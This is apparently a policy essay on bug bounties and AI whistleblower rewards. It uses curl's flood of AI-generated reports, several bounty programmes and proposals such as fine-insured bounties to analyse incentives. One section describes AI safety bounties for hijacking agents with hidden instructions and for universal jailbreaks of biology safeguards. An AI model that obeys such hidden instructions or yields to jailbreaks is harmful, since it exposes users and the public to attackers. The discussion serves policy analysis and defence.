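For about six years this worked well. Stenberg counted 520 reports in that time. The team confirmed 78 of them (15%) as security vulnerabilities, and another 104 described ordinary bugs. He marked only 11 as "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated reports. The rest were invalid in other ways.

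The share of valid reports fell sharply in 2025. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that by early July, about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine and about 20% were slop. Even if the team had discarded all the obvious slop, only about 6% of the remaining reports would have been genuine. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other people who submitted reports, but less visibly.

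Three or four members of the curl team each spent 30 minutes to three hours on a report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of them may have had only three hours a week for curl. When 15% of reports were genuine, the team had to check about seven to find one vulnerability, which took 10 to 80 hours. At 5%, it had to check 20, which took 30 to 240 hours.

curl's bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) suspected that money was a big part of the reason for the bad reports. But he also published a comparison from HackerOne, in which three other open-source projects that paid bounties, Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase in reports over the previous year. A bounty alone was evidently not enough to cause a flood, and Stenberg did not know why curl suffered more than the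 others.

### What happened after the money stopped

In late February Stenberg wrote that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", although the team had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub, which may have kept some people away. The team returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports. Reports then surged, but they were much better than before.

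| Period | Bounty | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to April 2025 | Yes | 520, or about 1.7 a week | 15% |
| January to early July 2025 | Yes | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| March and April 2026 | No | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

By late May, the team was receiving more than one report a day. Almost all of them involved AI to some degree, but Stenberg (2026) said in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem.

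Precision tripled after curl dropped its bounty, but better AI tools probably explain much of the change. The tools were improving quickly, and more than 20 other open-source projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they too were getting more and better reports. Ending the bounty may also have helped by removing people who were only after the money, but curl's figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

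A project can receive a flood of reports, including many valid ones, without paying for them. By November 2026 curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as in the nearly seven years when it paid for them. An AI safety office may still need a bounty, because an AI lab employee who reports a problem may lose her job, whereas somebody who reports a flaw in curl risks nothing and gets public credit.

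Credit can also attract weak claims. The curl project refused to issue a CVE (the public identifier of a recognised vulnerability) for one obscure bug. The person who had reported it appealed to MITRE, which oversees the CVE system. MITRE contacted the curl team in February, May and June 2026, when no bounty was at stake, before agreeing that the bug was not a vulnerability.

### Real flaws and slow repairs

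Rejecting every AI-assisted report would have been a mistake, even when slop was at its worst. According to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, two of the six reports that curl received in one week in December 2025 were clearly slop, but people had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic used the company's automated scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. The flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer, although Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and released a fix 29 days after the report, along with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

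The same scanner then sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single batch in November, at curl's invitation. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

- five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity
- 36 were ordinary bugs
- three were not bugs at all
- one was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about

Whether this batch was good depends on what counts as a valid report. Only 11% of the claims were vulnerabilities, but 91% identified something that needed fixing. Eleven of the problems were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them.

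More accurate reports can increase a small team's workload. The team can close a worthless report after disproving it, but for a real vulnerability it must write a patch, work out which versions are affected and publish an advisory. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, complained that very few people who report flaws help to fix them.

The curl team was so overloaded that it refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency arose that month, though he couldn't yet tell whether attackers had benefited. Since 26 October, the project has also asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws.

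An AI safety office could not copy either measure. It could hardly ignore warnings for a month, and publishing a whistleblower's report might reveal both her identity and the danger. Its job would be easier in one respect, because the lab, not the office, would have to fix the model. But if the office confirmed 50 problems and the lab had time to fix only ten before a launch, somebody would still have to decide whether to delay the launch.

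### How other programmes responded

The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid for curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions in spring 2026. Software companies had financed it since 2012, and it had awarded more than $1.5 million, 80% for finding flaws and 20% for repairs. HackerOne said AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The pause also ended the funding for Node's rewards, so Node.js announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that it would stop paying them, although it had seen no surge the year before.

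Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty in October. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed Google's reviewers. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had already complained in March about hallucinated bugs and trivial findings. So Google still had the problem after curl's reports improved, despite having far more staff than curl.

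GitHub (2026) kept paying bounties but split them into two tiers. Since 27 July, it has paid newcomers $5,000 for a high-severity flaw and members of an invitation-only group $20,000. A researcher can qualify for the group with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. This rewards the quality of past reports, so researchers gain nothing by sending many weak ones.

Unlike curl, which ended its bounty, OpenAI increased its rewards in November. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws more than quadrupled on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The largest base payment is $100,000, and bonuses can raise it to $172,000. OpenAI pays more for high-quality reports and says that a reliable demonstration of a flaw helps its engineers develop a fix. Its engineers also use its own models to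 reproduce flaws and test repairs. curl's team of seven, most of them part-time, could not run such a programme, so the same flood of AI-written reports can justify ending a bounty at one organisation and raising it at another.

### Bounties for flaws in AI safety

Several AI labs also pay outsiders to report safety flaws in their products. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as an attacker hijacking a user's AI agent with hidden instructions. To qualify, the hijacking must work at least 50% of the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs private bounties for some of them. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled to $50,000 its reward for a universal jailbreak that defeats its safeguards on a predefined biology challenge. Participants must apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

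*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes similar schemes at Anthropic and Google. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks that get its models to answer a set of harmful biology questions. It also requires participants to apply or be invited, and to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws such as AI systems that take harmful actions or leak private data, but nothing for making a model produce forbidden content.

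The post makes a good objection to OpenAI's 50% threshold, which protects reviewers from flukes but can also exclude a real danger. If hidden instructions worked on only 5% of agents, an attacker who targeted 1,000 of them would still hijack about 50.

OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports when the post was written, and its recent payments averaged $250. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that the systems are mostly robust, but it is also possible that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI interprets the rules narrowly. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects, so outsiders can't calculate the programme's precision.

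These bounties reward people who show a lab that its model has a flaw, but not employees who show that the lab knew about a flaw and hid it.

### Filters for a claim about a misreported test

Suppose Ana works at an AI lab and reports that its model produced workable attack plans in 5 of 100 trials, while the lab told the public that the model had produced none. Some of the filters that bug bounties use would work better than others on her claim.

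Requiring proof that a flaw can be reproduced works best for software. Stenberg asks people to send a small program that triggers the flaw, which his team can then run. This also shifts work from the team to the person reporting. A regulator could rerun the lab's test, but that wouldn't settle Ana's claim. Even if the model produces an attack plan in 5% of trials, 20 new trials would produce none about 36% of the time. The lab may also have changed the model since the original test.

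Her claim is about what the lab saw and what it said, so the closest she can come to a reproduction is to provide a copy of the original test log, the public statement, and directions to the log on the company's computers. A regulator with the power to demand that log could quickly check whether her copy was genuine. Without that power, it would have to decide whether to trust her copy, even though somebody could use AI to forge a convincing one.

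The documents might still not prove misconduct, because the lab could argue that the five successes came from a faulty test and that it was right to exclude them. A reproduction can show that something happened, but an expert has to decide whether it matters. Anthropic's scanner sent curl a reproduction with each of its 45 claims, and curl's team decided that 40 of them were not vulnerabilities.

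Reputation scores would be almost useless for Ana. HackerOne lowers a user's score when a project rejects their report, and GitHub now limits people with weak records to four initial submissions. Stenberg found that such scores did little to deter newcomers, who could open another account. Ana may make only one report in her career, so she would have no record, and she could never build one if she reported anonymously. An office could ask for proof that she works at the lab, but that would show only that she had access to the evidence, not that her claim is true.

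A refundable deposit would deter strangers, but Stenberg rejected a fee for curl because handling international payments and disputed charges would create more work, and because a fee would keep out some people with real findings. A $500 deposit would have equalled curl's reward for a low-severity flaw. That sum would matter less next to a whistleblower award, but deciding who gets a refund would be harder. An office that refunded any reasonable report would have to judge whether Ana's was reasonable even if the lab had a good explanation, and each refusal could start another dispute.

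Invitation-only entry could work well if the regulator issued the invitations. The regulator could open the bounty to every current and former employee and contractor of the labs it oversees, much as the car safety programme does, without requiring proof of skill. A lab that chose whom to invite could leave out its critics. It could also demand a nondisclosure agreement like those in the private biology bounties, which would defeat the purpose of a whistleblower programme.

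Bans would be easier to enforce against employees than against anonymous accounts, because an employee can't invent a new identity once the office has checked who she is. But bans would deter few false reports from people who planned to report only once. curl also publicly ridicules people who send it slop, but a safety office that did this would frighten away honest employees who weren't sure of their evidence. The office could reasonably ban someone for forging a test log, but not for interpreting a real one differently from the lab.

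Employees are unlikely to flood the office with reports. If a lab has 5,000 staff and 1% of them file a report each year, the office receives 50. The number could rise if employees used AI to compare every internal log with every public statement and reported each mismatch. Many of those reports would probably be accurate but unimportant, like the scanner's. But the office would know who sent them and could ask those employees for the three most serious.

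Outsiders are a bigger risk. Anyone could ask an AI model to search a lab's published safety reports for inconsistencies and then submit hundreds of claims, all quoting real documents. The office couldn't dismiss these claims by running a program, as curl's team often can, and a few might be right. It could limit awards to insiders and put their reports in a separate queue that staff read first. The public could still send warnings without being paid, but curl's experience in 2026 suggests that many people might do so.

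## Three plans to pay AI industry insiders

Three plans would pay people in or around the AI industry for exposing wrongdoing. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would reward reports of export violations, such as smuggling advanced AI chips to China. Beri and Baker propose an office that would reward people who report violations of AI regulations. Extinction Bounties proposes a system called fine-insured bounties, which would impose enormous fines for developing dangerous AI and give a prize to whoever exposes it first.

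| | Chip bill | Beri and Baker's office | Fine-insured bounties |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | A fine for an export violation | A sanction for breaking an AI regulation | A conviction for developing prohibited AI |
| Who funds it | The offender, through a fund that receives the fines | The offender, through the sanction | The offender's insurer |
| Who may claim | Almost anyone, with limits on compliance and audit staff | Mainly insiders, though perhaps not auditors on equal terms | Whoever exposes the violation first |
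| Does internal reporting count? | Not towards the award, except for compliance and audit staff | The plan doesn't say | No, and it could cost the claimant the prize |
| How it handles false claims | Perjury, and bans for repeat offenders | Good screening, and advice before filing | No payment without a conviction |

### Rewards for exposing chip smuggling

Suppose Ana works for a company that sells servers, and learns that a shipment of AI chips is going to a country the company has no licence to supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has to establish what the chips were, where they went and whether anyone had a licence. This may take a lot of work because smugglers use shell companies, but investigators can establish most of it from serial numbers and shipping records. If the company pays a $20 million fine, Ana's award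 is between $2 million and $6 million.

The researcher in Bullock and Arnold's case could not use this law, however good her evidence, because her company doesn't break an export rule by launching a model that can plan cyberattacks.

The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026, and Senator Mike Rounds, one of its sponsors, said he would work with the House to get it to the president (Sen. Warner's office, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved its own version, as the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation* announced. The vote was 43 to 1 on 22 April, and the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page lists it as the latest action on that version. There seems to be no public record of a full House vote.

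The bill could also pass as part of the annual defence bill. Its House sponsor offered it as an amendment in June (Kean, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*), but it is unclear whether the House accepted it. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) named three chip bills that senators expected to include in their version, but not this one.

The Senate's text sets no minimum fine for an award. The House bill as introduced required the government to collect more than $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* summary. If the fine were $500,000, a whistleblower could receive between $50,000 and $150,000 under the Senate's text and nothing under the original House bill. Even under the Senate's text, the Commerce Department "may" pay an award but doesn't have to. The award is also a share of the fine alone, so a whistleblower would apparently receive nothing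 if the government seized the chips but imposed no fine.

The bill does not require employees to report internally first. It has no look-back period, and the award depends only on accuracy, relevance, timeliness and usefulness. An employee who spends three months trying to persuade her manager gets no credit for doing so, and the delay may reduce her award.

The bill also seems to repeat the problem that defeated Somers's Dodd-Frank claim in *Digital Realty*. It bans retaliation against a whistleblower for reporting to her employer, but defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Department. If the company fires Ana after she has told only her manager, a court could decide she was never a whistleblower. Congress could fix this by adding internal reports to the definition.

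The U.S. Senate bill deals with weak reports more directly than the SEC does. It requires the Commerce Department to decide within 60 days whether a report is credible, and lets the department ban a person who has sent several that weren't credible. Unlike the SEC's bar, this ban could stop someone who sends thousands of bad tips and never asks for money, but that person could get around it by reporting anonymously, which the bill also allows. To win an award, a person must submit the information under penalty of perjury, and anyone who knowingly lies loses the protection against retaliation.

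Fines from whistleblower cases would pay for the awards and for the staff who review reports. That could work for smuggling, where a single fine may be many millions of dollars, but an AI safety office would need other funding if its fines were small. After a 30% award, a $1 million fine leaves $700,000, enough to pay little more than one engineer at Anthropic's median pay.

### Beri and Baker's whistleblower office

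To find out what makes people report, Beri and Baker randomly selected 30 cases from 1970 onwards from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower organisation. They usually spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, looking for 58 details in interviews, news reports and academic work. They left details blank rather than guess, so many of their figures are minimums.

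At least 26 of the 30 people (87%) seemed to have a moral motive, at least ten had a grudge, and eight (27%) had a financial motive. For five of those eight, the money would come from outside their organisation, for example as a bounty. For five, including two who had both motives, it would come from the organisation itself, as when an auditor expects to be paid for finding fraud. Half of the 30 made their first report internally, but at least 25 (83%) made their last one to somebody outside.

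The share with a financial motive, eight of 30, probably understates the effect a bounty could have, because so few of the 30 used a channel that offered one. It is also imprecise, because even if the 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, the result would be consistent with a true share between about 12% and 46%.

The lists are not representative, because they contain famous people whose reports succeeded. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and think it explains why only 13% of their sample sought anonymity.

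Sampling famous whistleblowers probably distorts the figure for internal reporting too. Suppose 100 employees report problems to their companies, which fix 90 of them. The other ten employees go to the press and become famous, as do ten people who went straight to the press. Half of these 20 famous people reported internally first, compared with 100 of all 110 people who reported a problem. The true share at an ordinary company could be much higher than 50%, and the study can't show whether a bounty would lower that share.

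The cases are also an imperfect match for AI labs. The most common industry was intelligence, with 20% of the cases, and 43% of the organisations were part of a government. All of the cases date from 2020 or earlier, before today's AI labs were large companies.

The proposed office would serve the whole industry and pay a percentage of each sanction. Beri and Baker suggest starting from the SEC's 10–30% and going higher if sanctions are too small for that share to make up for a lost career in AI. The award should stay below the sanction, because otherwise a company and an employee could break the law together, report it and split the profit. They would also let people report anonymously and offer special visas to foreign whistleblowers.

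None of their ten recommendations says whether employees should report internally first. One is for a ban on retaliation like the one in Dodd-Frank, which would leave people who report only internally unprotected, as Somers was.

Beri and Baker argue that only successful false tips weaken compliance. They also say existing offices already sift through tens of thousands of unhelpful tips a year, but they base this on the SEC's totals of tips and awards for fiscal 2024, which don't show how many tips were unhelpful. They still take the workload seriously and recommend more staff to handle it than the SEC has.

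Their most promising filter is an advice service. A researcher who has seen one worrying test could ask whether she has reasonable cause to believe her company broke a rule. If the adviser tells her it probably didn't, the office avoids a weak report and she doesn't risk her job for nothing. The adviser would have to keep the conversation confidential even from the office's investigators, or researchers with doubts would be afraid to ask.

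Without regulations to enforce, the office would have no sanctions to share. Beri and Baker describe it as a way to make other AI rules more effective.

### How fine-insured bounties work

Fine-insured bounties come from the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* to replace most police and prosecutors with people who work for rewards. His system has four steps:

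1. The state sets a fine and a bounty for each crime.
2. Everyone buys insurance that would cover their fines, up to at least a few million dollars.
3. A bounty hunter pays to collect evidence and takes the accused to court.
4. If the court convicts, the insurer pays the fine and the bounty hunter collects the bounty.

An insurer that has to pay its clients' fines has a reason to stop them breaking the law. It can charge risky clients more, watch them or limit what they do. Hanson says that others had proposed many similar changes.

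In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, a follow-up, Hanson considers setting the fine at the harm a crime does, divided by the chance of catching it, plus the cost of enforcement. If the state catches a quarter of crimes that each do $10 million of harm, and enforcement costs $500,000, the fine is $40.5 million. A company that expects to pay this a quarter of the time loses about $10.1 million on average, close to the harm it causes, so it would break the law only if it gained more than that.

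A LessWrong post, *fine insured bounties as ai deterrent*, applied the idea to AI and called it a "hare-brained scheme". In the post's example, Arkansas fines people $1,000 for advancing AI and gives the money to whoever turned them in. The more co-workers a developer had, the more likely it would be that one of them would report everybody. Insurers could raise premiums for people who had bought a lot of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, even without proof of wrongdoing.

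Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* proposes far larger fines, matched to the harm a rogue AI could do. Suppose that training a model raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, the expected harm is $80 billion. If the state catches half of such projects, Hanson's formula gives a fine of $160 billion before enforcement costs.

It is hard to see who would insure a lab against that. Hanson had in mind policies of a few million dollars. If every insurer refused, the system would amount to a ban. Advocates of fine-insured bounties might welcome a ban, but they would lose the insurers that were meant to supervise the labs. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* suggests ordinary jail for people who can't pay and treats compulsory insurance as an open question.

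A bigger problem is deciding what counts as a violation. Hanson proposed a different way to enforce existing criminal law. Extinction Bounties needs a new crime, and says its details "can, and probably should, be left a little fuzzy". Existing models would generally be allowed, while training a more powerful one would probably be an offence. With the offence this vague, a researcher could not know whether she had seen a violation, and an insurer could not work out what to charge.

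### Bribes, friendly reports and false accusations

Hanson warned that a large gap between the fine and the bounty can lead people to create crimes. The gap also leaves room for a bribe. Extinction Bounties describes a hypothetical case in which a lab faces a $50 million fine and the witness could claim $10 million. Both would be better off if the lab paid the witness any amount between those two sums to stay silent.

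Raising the bounty makes an insider's silence more expensive to buy, but it also lets the lab recover more of the fine through a friendly employee. With a $50 million fine and a $45 million bounty, the lab could have that employee report the violation first and hand the bounty back, so the violation would cost it only $5 million. A lab that can arrange either deal with one insider will choose the cheaper one, paying either the bounty for silence or the fine minus the bounty. The best the state can do is set the bounty at half the fine. The lab then expects to lose $25 million, half of what the law intended.

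Both tricks have limits. If five witnesses could each claim $10 million, buying them all off would cost at least as much as the fine. The state could also refuse to pay anyone who took part in the violation, but it would first have to discover the arrangement.

Extinction Bounties relies on convictions to deter false accusations, but England's experience gives some reason to doubt that this would work. For centuries England paid rewards for convicting criminals, and in the 1750s Stephen MacDaniel's gang collected them by framing people for robbery. Because the gang was paid only for convictions, it worked hard to produce convincing evidence. Hanson would make bounty hunters responsible for any harm they cause in pursuing a suspect. That is a better deterrent, but it would also frighten an honest researcher who wasn't sure she could prove her case.

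### What a first-to-report prize does to internal reporting

If only the first reporter is paid, an employee who tells her company and waits takes a large risk. Suppose Ana and ten colleagues know about a violation that carries a $10 million prize, and each colleague has a 1% chance of reporting it each day. If Ana files today, she is first. The table shows what happens if she gives her company time to respond.

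| Time Ana waits | Chance that she is still first | Average value of the prize to her |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $10 million |
| 1 day | 90% | $9 million |
| 7 days | 50% | $4.9 million |
| 30 days | 5% | $490,000 |

These figures assume that the case is certain to succeed and that her colleagues ignore each other. In reality, they would know that the others were making the same calculation and would probably hurry. Ana is even more likely to miss the award if she tells the company, because a manager or compliance officer who hears about the problem from her can report it before she does. Under the SEC's rules, she could share an award with Ben if he reported first, but under this plan she would get nothing.

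The hurry could also lower the quality of reports. An employee who needs another week to check whether a test was faulty may report before she finishes. If the prize went to the first person to convince a court, as Hanson's description suggests, she would have a reason to build a strong case but also to hide it from everyone at work.

A look-back period of, say, ten days would remove much of this problem, because Ana would keep her place in the queue while her company responded. Extinction Bounties proposes no such rule, and its plan is meant to make colleagues worry about who might report them.

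An insurer might be a better channel than a manager. An insurer that would have to pay a $50 million fine should be glad to give $1 million to a researcher who warns it before the lab commits the violation. This would reward reports that prevent violations, which the SEC's formula can't do. But once a violation had happened, the insurer would lose $50 million if the violation became public, so it might prefer to pay the researcher to keep quiet.

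### An award compared with a researcher's equity

California could pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties under SB 53, a 2025 law. The law requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and follow them, and it protects some employees who report serious dangers. It allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation but offers no bounty.

Under the SEC's formula, a whistleblower would get nothing from the maximum penalty for one violation, because penalties must total more than $1 million.

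| Violations at the maximum | Total penalty | Award at 10–30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | Nothing ($100,000 to $300,000 without the SEC's minimum) |
| 2 | $2 million | $200,000 to $600,000 |
| 6 | $6 million | $600,000 to $1.8 million |
| 17 | $17 million | $1.7 million to $5.1 million |

An engineer at Anthropic's median pay of $557,000 receives about $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity. If the SEC's minimum didn't apply, the highest award for one violation would about equal a year of that equity. For an award to reach the $1.7 million that OpenAI initially made conditional on one departing employee's silence, the court would have to impose the maximum penalty for six violations and the whistleblower would have to receive the full 30%. At 10%, it would take 17 violations.

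An employee who reports may keep her equity. Between 20% and 30% of the people in Beri and Baker's sample were unjustly dismissed. If a median engineer has a 25% chance of being fired, and being fired would cost her four years of future equity, or about $1.1 million, she would lose about $280,000 on average. A 25% chance of winning a $300,000 award would be worth only $75,000 to her on average.

Raising the percentage wouldn't help much, because even the whole $1 million penalty would be less than two years' pay for a whistleblower. If Sam Altman is right that Meta offered several OpenAI employees $100 million signing bonuses, the award would hardly matter to the most sought-after researchers. A bounty under SB 53 would need much larger penalties or another source of money.

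### Paying when there is no fine

A flat prize, like a bug bounty, would not depend on a penalty. For example, a regulator could charge five labs $2 million a year each and use the money for up to ten prizes of $1 million. The regulator could pay a researcher whose warning led her company to postpone a dangerous launch, even if the company had broken no law.

The regulator would have to decide, without a court's help, what deserved a prize. It would also have to avoid paying for ordinary work, since researchers warn their companies about flaws every day. It could pay only when a company had rejected a warning and later accepted that it was right, or when independent experts confirmed the warning.

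A grant would instead cover what a person loses by reporting, such as legal fees or a year's salary after she is fired. If the grant depended on her report being reasonable, she would not need to exaggerate the danger or wait for it to become a violation. A $280,000 grant, paid only if she lost her job, would not make up for the engineer's four years of lost equity, but she could count on it more than on an award. A grant would attract fewer opportunists because it would leave nobody richer than before, but it would also persuade fewer people who expected reporting to end their careers in AI.

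### Should safety researchers qualify?

Safety researchers are the most likely to see a dangerous test result, and their employers already pay them to find such results. Paying them again could reward them for doing their job badly. Suppose a tester finds a serious flaw three weeks before a launch. She gets no bounty if she reports it and the company fixes it, but she might receive part of a large penalty against the company if she says nothing until the model has hurt somebody.

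How serious this is depends on what the law penalizes. If a company owes a penalty whenever its model causes harm, the tester could gain by waiting. If the offence is lying about test results, she usually wouldn't gain, because a company that never heard about the flaw didn't lie about it. SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, so a tester who hid a result would probably ruin her claim. Her dated test logs would also show how long she had kept quiet.

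The chip bill would restrict compliance and audit staff much as the SEC does, with similar exceptions, including one after 120 days. But its wording is looser. The SEC restricts employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, while the U.S. Senate's text refers to "an employee of an entity that conducts compliance or internal audits" for the offender. Read broadly, that could include everyone at a company with its own compliance department. An AI law with the same wording could leave red team members unsure whether the restriction applied to them.

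Beri and Baker suggest, more gently, that people such as auditors should perhaps not be eligible on equal terms because they already have strong incentives to find and report wrongdoing. That is true of finding problems, but a safety researcher's salary gives her a reason not to go to a regulator after her company has ignored her.

Excluding safety staff altogether would also make most of the witnesses ineligible. If 12 people have seen a test result and nine of them work on safety, only the other three could claim a bounty, and those three might understand the result least.

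A reasonable compromise would be to pay safety researchers for exposing concealment but not for finding safety flaws. A researcher would have to give the company her result in writing, and could claim a bounty only if the company then misreported it or launched in breach of the rules. The usual objection to requiring internal reports first is that most employees risk retaliation when they complain to their company. That objection is weaker here because a safety researcher who reports a bad result is doing what the company asked. Any waiting period before she can report externally should end when the company decides to launch.

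She would still be an obvious suspect if the regulator called the next day. The law would have to protect her even if the company could guess who had reported it.

Outside evaluators are a harder case because labs choose whether to let them test a model before launch, and might stop doing so if an evaluator's staff could earn millions from what they found. Unless the law required labs to give evaluators access, a regulator could reasonably deny them bounties while protecting their right to report.

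Under a fine-insured bounty, safety researchers might themselves be reported. They sometimes train models to misbehave to study the behaviour, and a vague ban on dangerous AI could make that an offence. Extinction Bounties accepts that large fines and vague rules could discourage safety research. A researcher who needed to run such an experiment would have to trust every colleague who knew about it not to report it for the bounty.

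## Trust inside research teams and the AI lab disputes of 2024 to 2026

A safety researcher often needs colleagues to tell her whether an odd test result is a real danger or a broken test. Critics fear that a whistleblower bounty would make her show the result to fewer colleagues.

The damage would show in everyday work. Staff would hold back early results until they felt sure of them, write incident notes with a lawyer in mind, and keep off the mailing list any colleagues who seemed likely to report. Suppose a researcher, Ana, has a flawed result, and each colleague who sees it has an independent 10% chance of spotting the flaw. If she shows it to 12 people, there is a 72% chance that someone spots the flaw, but if she shows it only to the three she trusts most, the chance is 27%. Counting whistleblower reports would not reveal this loss, because nobody would know what the other nine might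 have noticed.

Managers might also restrict information. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, an article from the University of Texas's McCombs business school, describes a model by a researcher named Zheng in which companies respond to very large rewards by telling their employees less. Beyond a certain size, a larger reward leads to fewer reports because employees no longer know enough to make one. This is a prediction, not an observation of real companies, but it means a bounty could damage trust without bringing in more reports.

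### Suspicion as a deterrent

Supporters of fine-insured bounties, which would reward the first person to expose prohibited AI development, want colleagues to distrust each other. *Extinction Bounties* describes labs with "extreme scrutiny and suspicion", where a co-worker, an intern or the boss might be secretly collecting evidence. It compares companies that take risks with such AI to organised crime, which depends on a code of silence.

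The argument is sound for a group that is planning a violation. If ten people must keep a secret and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is about a 60% chance that nobody does. If a bounty raises each person's chance of reporting to 20%, that falls to 11%, and the group may decide not to commit the violation.

Some experiments support this. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes one in which rewarding the first member to report a price-fixing cartel led to a lot of reporting and strongly deterred people from forming cartels. In another, on bribery, rewards combined with an amnesty worked well when a company and an official dealt with each other only once, but much less well when they had a continuing relationship. Colleagues at a lab work together every day, so the result for continuing relationships is probably the better guide.

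The participants in these experiments knew when they were breaking the rules. Whether people at an AI lab would know depends on the offence. If the law punishes lying about test results, a manager can stay safe by telling the truth, and a researcher can share an odd result without worrying. Under a vague ban on "dangerous" development, even innocent people have reason to be guarded.

Even a clear offence could make honest people more careful about what they write. Suppose Ana writes that a result scares her. The lab then finds a fault in the test, reruns the test properly and truthfully announces that the model passed. A colleague who never heard about the fault could still see her note as evidence of a cover-up, and the lab's lawyers might tell staff to put less in writing.

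Lawyers have other reasons to give that advice. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that California's attorney general had already issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI by the start of October 2026. A bounty would add to this pressure, though nobody knows by how much. A regulator could limit the effect by saying in advance that it won't treat a note raising a concern as proof of a violation if the company later had a good reason to disagree with it.

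### Does money weaken the motive to report?

Trust between colleagues also depends on why they think people report. Most researchers could work happily beside someone who would report only a serious lie, but they would be warier of someone looking for a payout. Money could weaken the moral motive, an effect called crowding out, and turn the first kind of colleague into the second or into someone who doesn't report at all.

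In *The incentives matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) used experimental surveys to compare rewards with legal duties, penalties for silence and protection from retaliation. They found that a small reward could make people less willing to report than no reward. But the cases were hypothetical, so respondents could say they would report without taking any risk.

*Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, 2017), a study of 166 graduate accounting students, also found that a reward programme could lead to less reporting than having no programme. ASIS (2018), an association of security professionals, explains that a reward can lead people to think mainly about money, which leaves them little reason to report when no money is available.

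Participants were more likely to delay a report strategically when a fraud had to reach a certain size before it earned a reward, according to a university summary by Hellegaard (2017). A bounty attached to California's SB 53 would have this serious flaw if it copied the SEC's minimum. A researcher would earn nothing for reporting her lab's first violation, so she would have a reason to wait for the second.

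In another laboratory experiment, described in *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) gave participants the chance to report another person's misconduct. Participants reported more often when they were rewarded for it or fined for staying silent. Telling them to report also increased reporting, which suggests that a clear duty to report could have some effect without a bounty.

Butler and colleagues studied how money and the fear of other people's opinions affect whistleblowing. They divided 471 participants into small "firms", each with a manager and two employees, and a separate "public". A manager could break the law to double the firm's shared fund, at a cost of $1 to each of six members of the public. The employees decided in advance whether to report this. A report cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In half of the versions, the employee also received a $5 reward, for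 a net gain of $2.50.

The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that the manager's conduct had cost them money, and whether those members could send the reporter a smiling, neutral or frowning face.

| Did the public know of the harm? | Could they send faces? | Would report without a reward | Would report for a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
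| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

The reward raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four situations. It made no difference in the fourth, where the public knew about the harm but couldn't respond. The researchers had not designed the experiment to explain this, but they suggest that visible harm may already give people a moral reason to report, which the money displaces. This exception is somewhat worrying for AI, because a confidential report about a danger to the public resembles that fourth situation. But only 46 employees were in that situation.

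The faces the public could send did not put employees off more when there was a reward, which suggests that employees did not expect the public to look down on paid reporters. When the public knew about the harm, the chance of being judged made employees much more willing to report for money. However, the manager and the other employee could not send faces, and a researcher who reports her lab may care much more about her colleagues' judgment than about strangers'.

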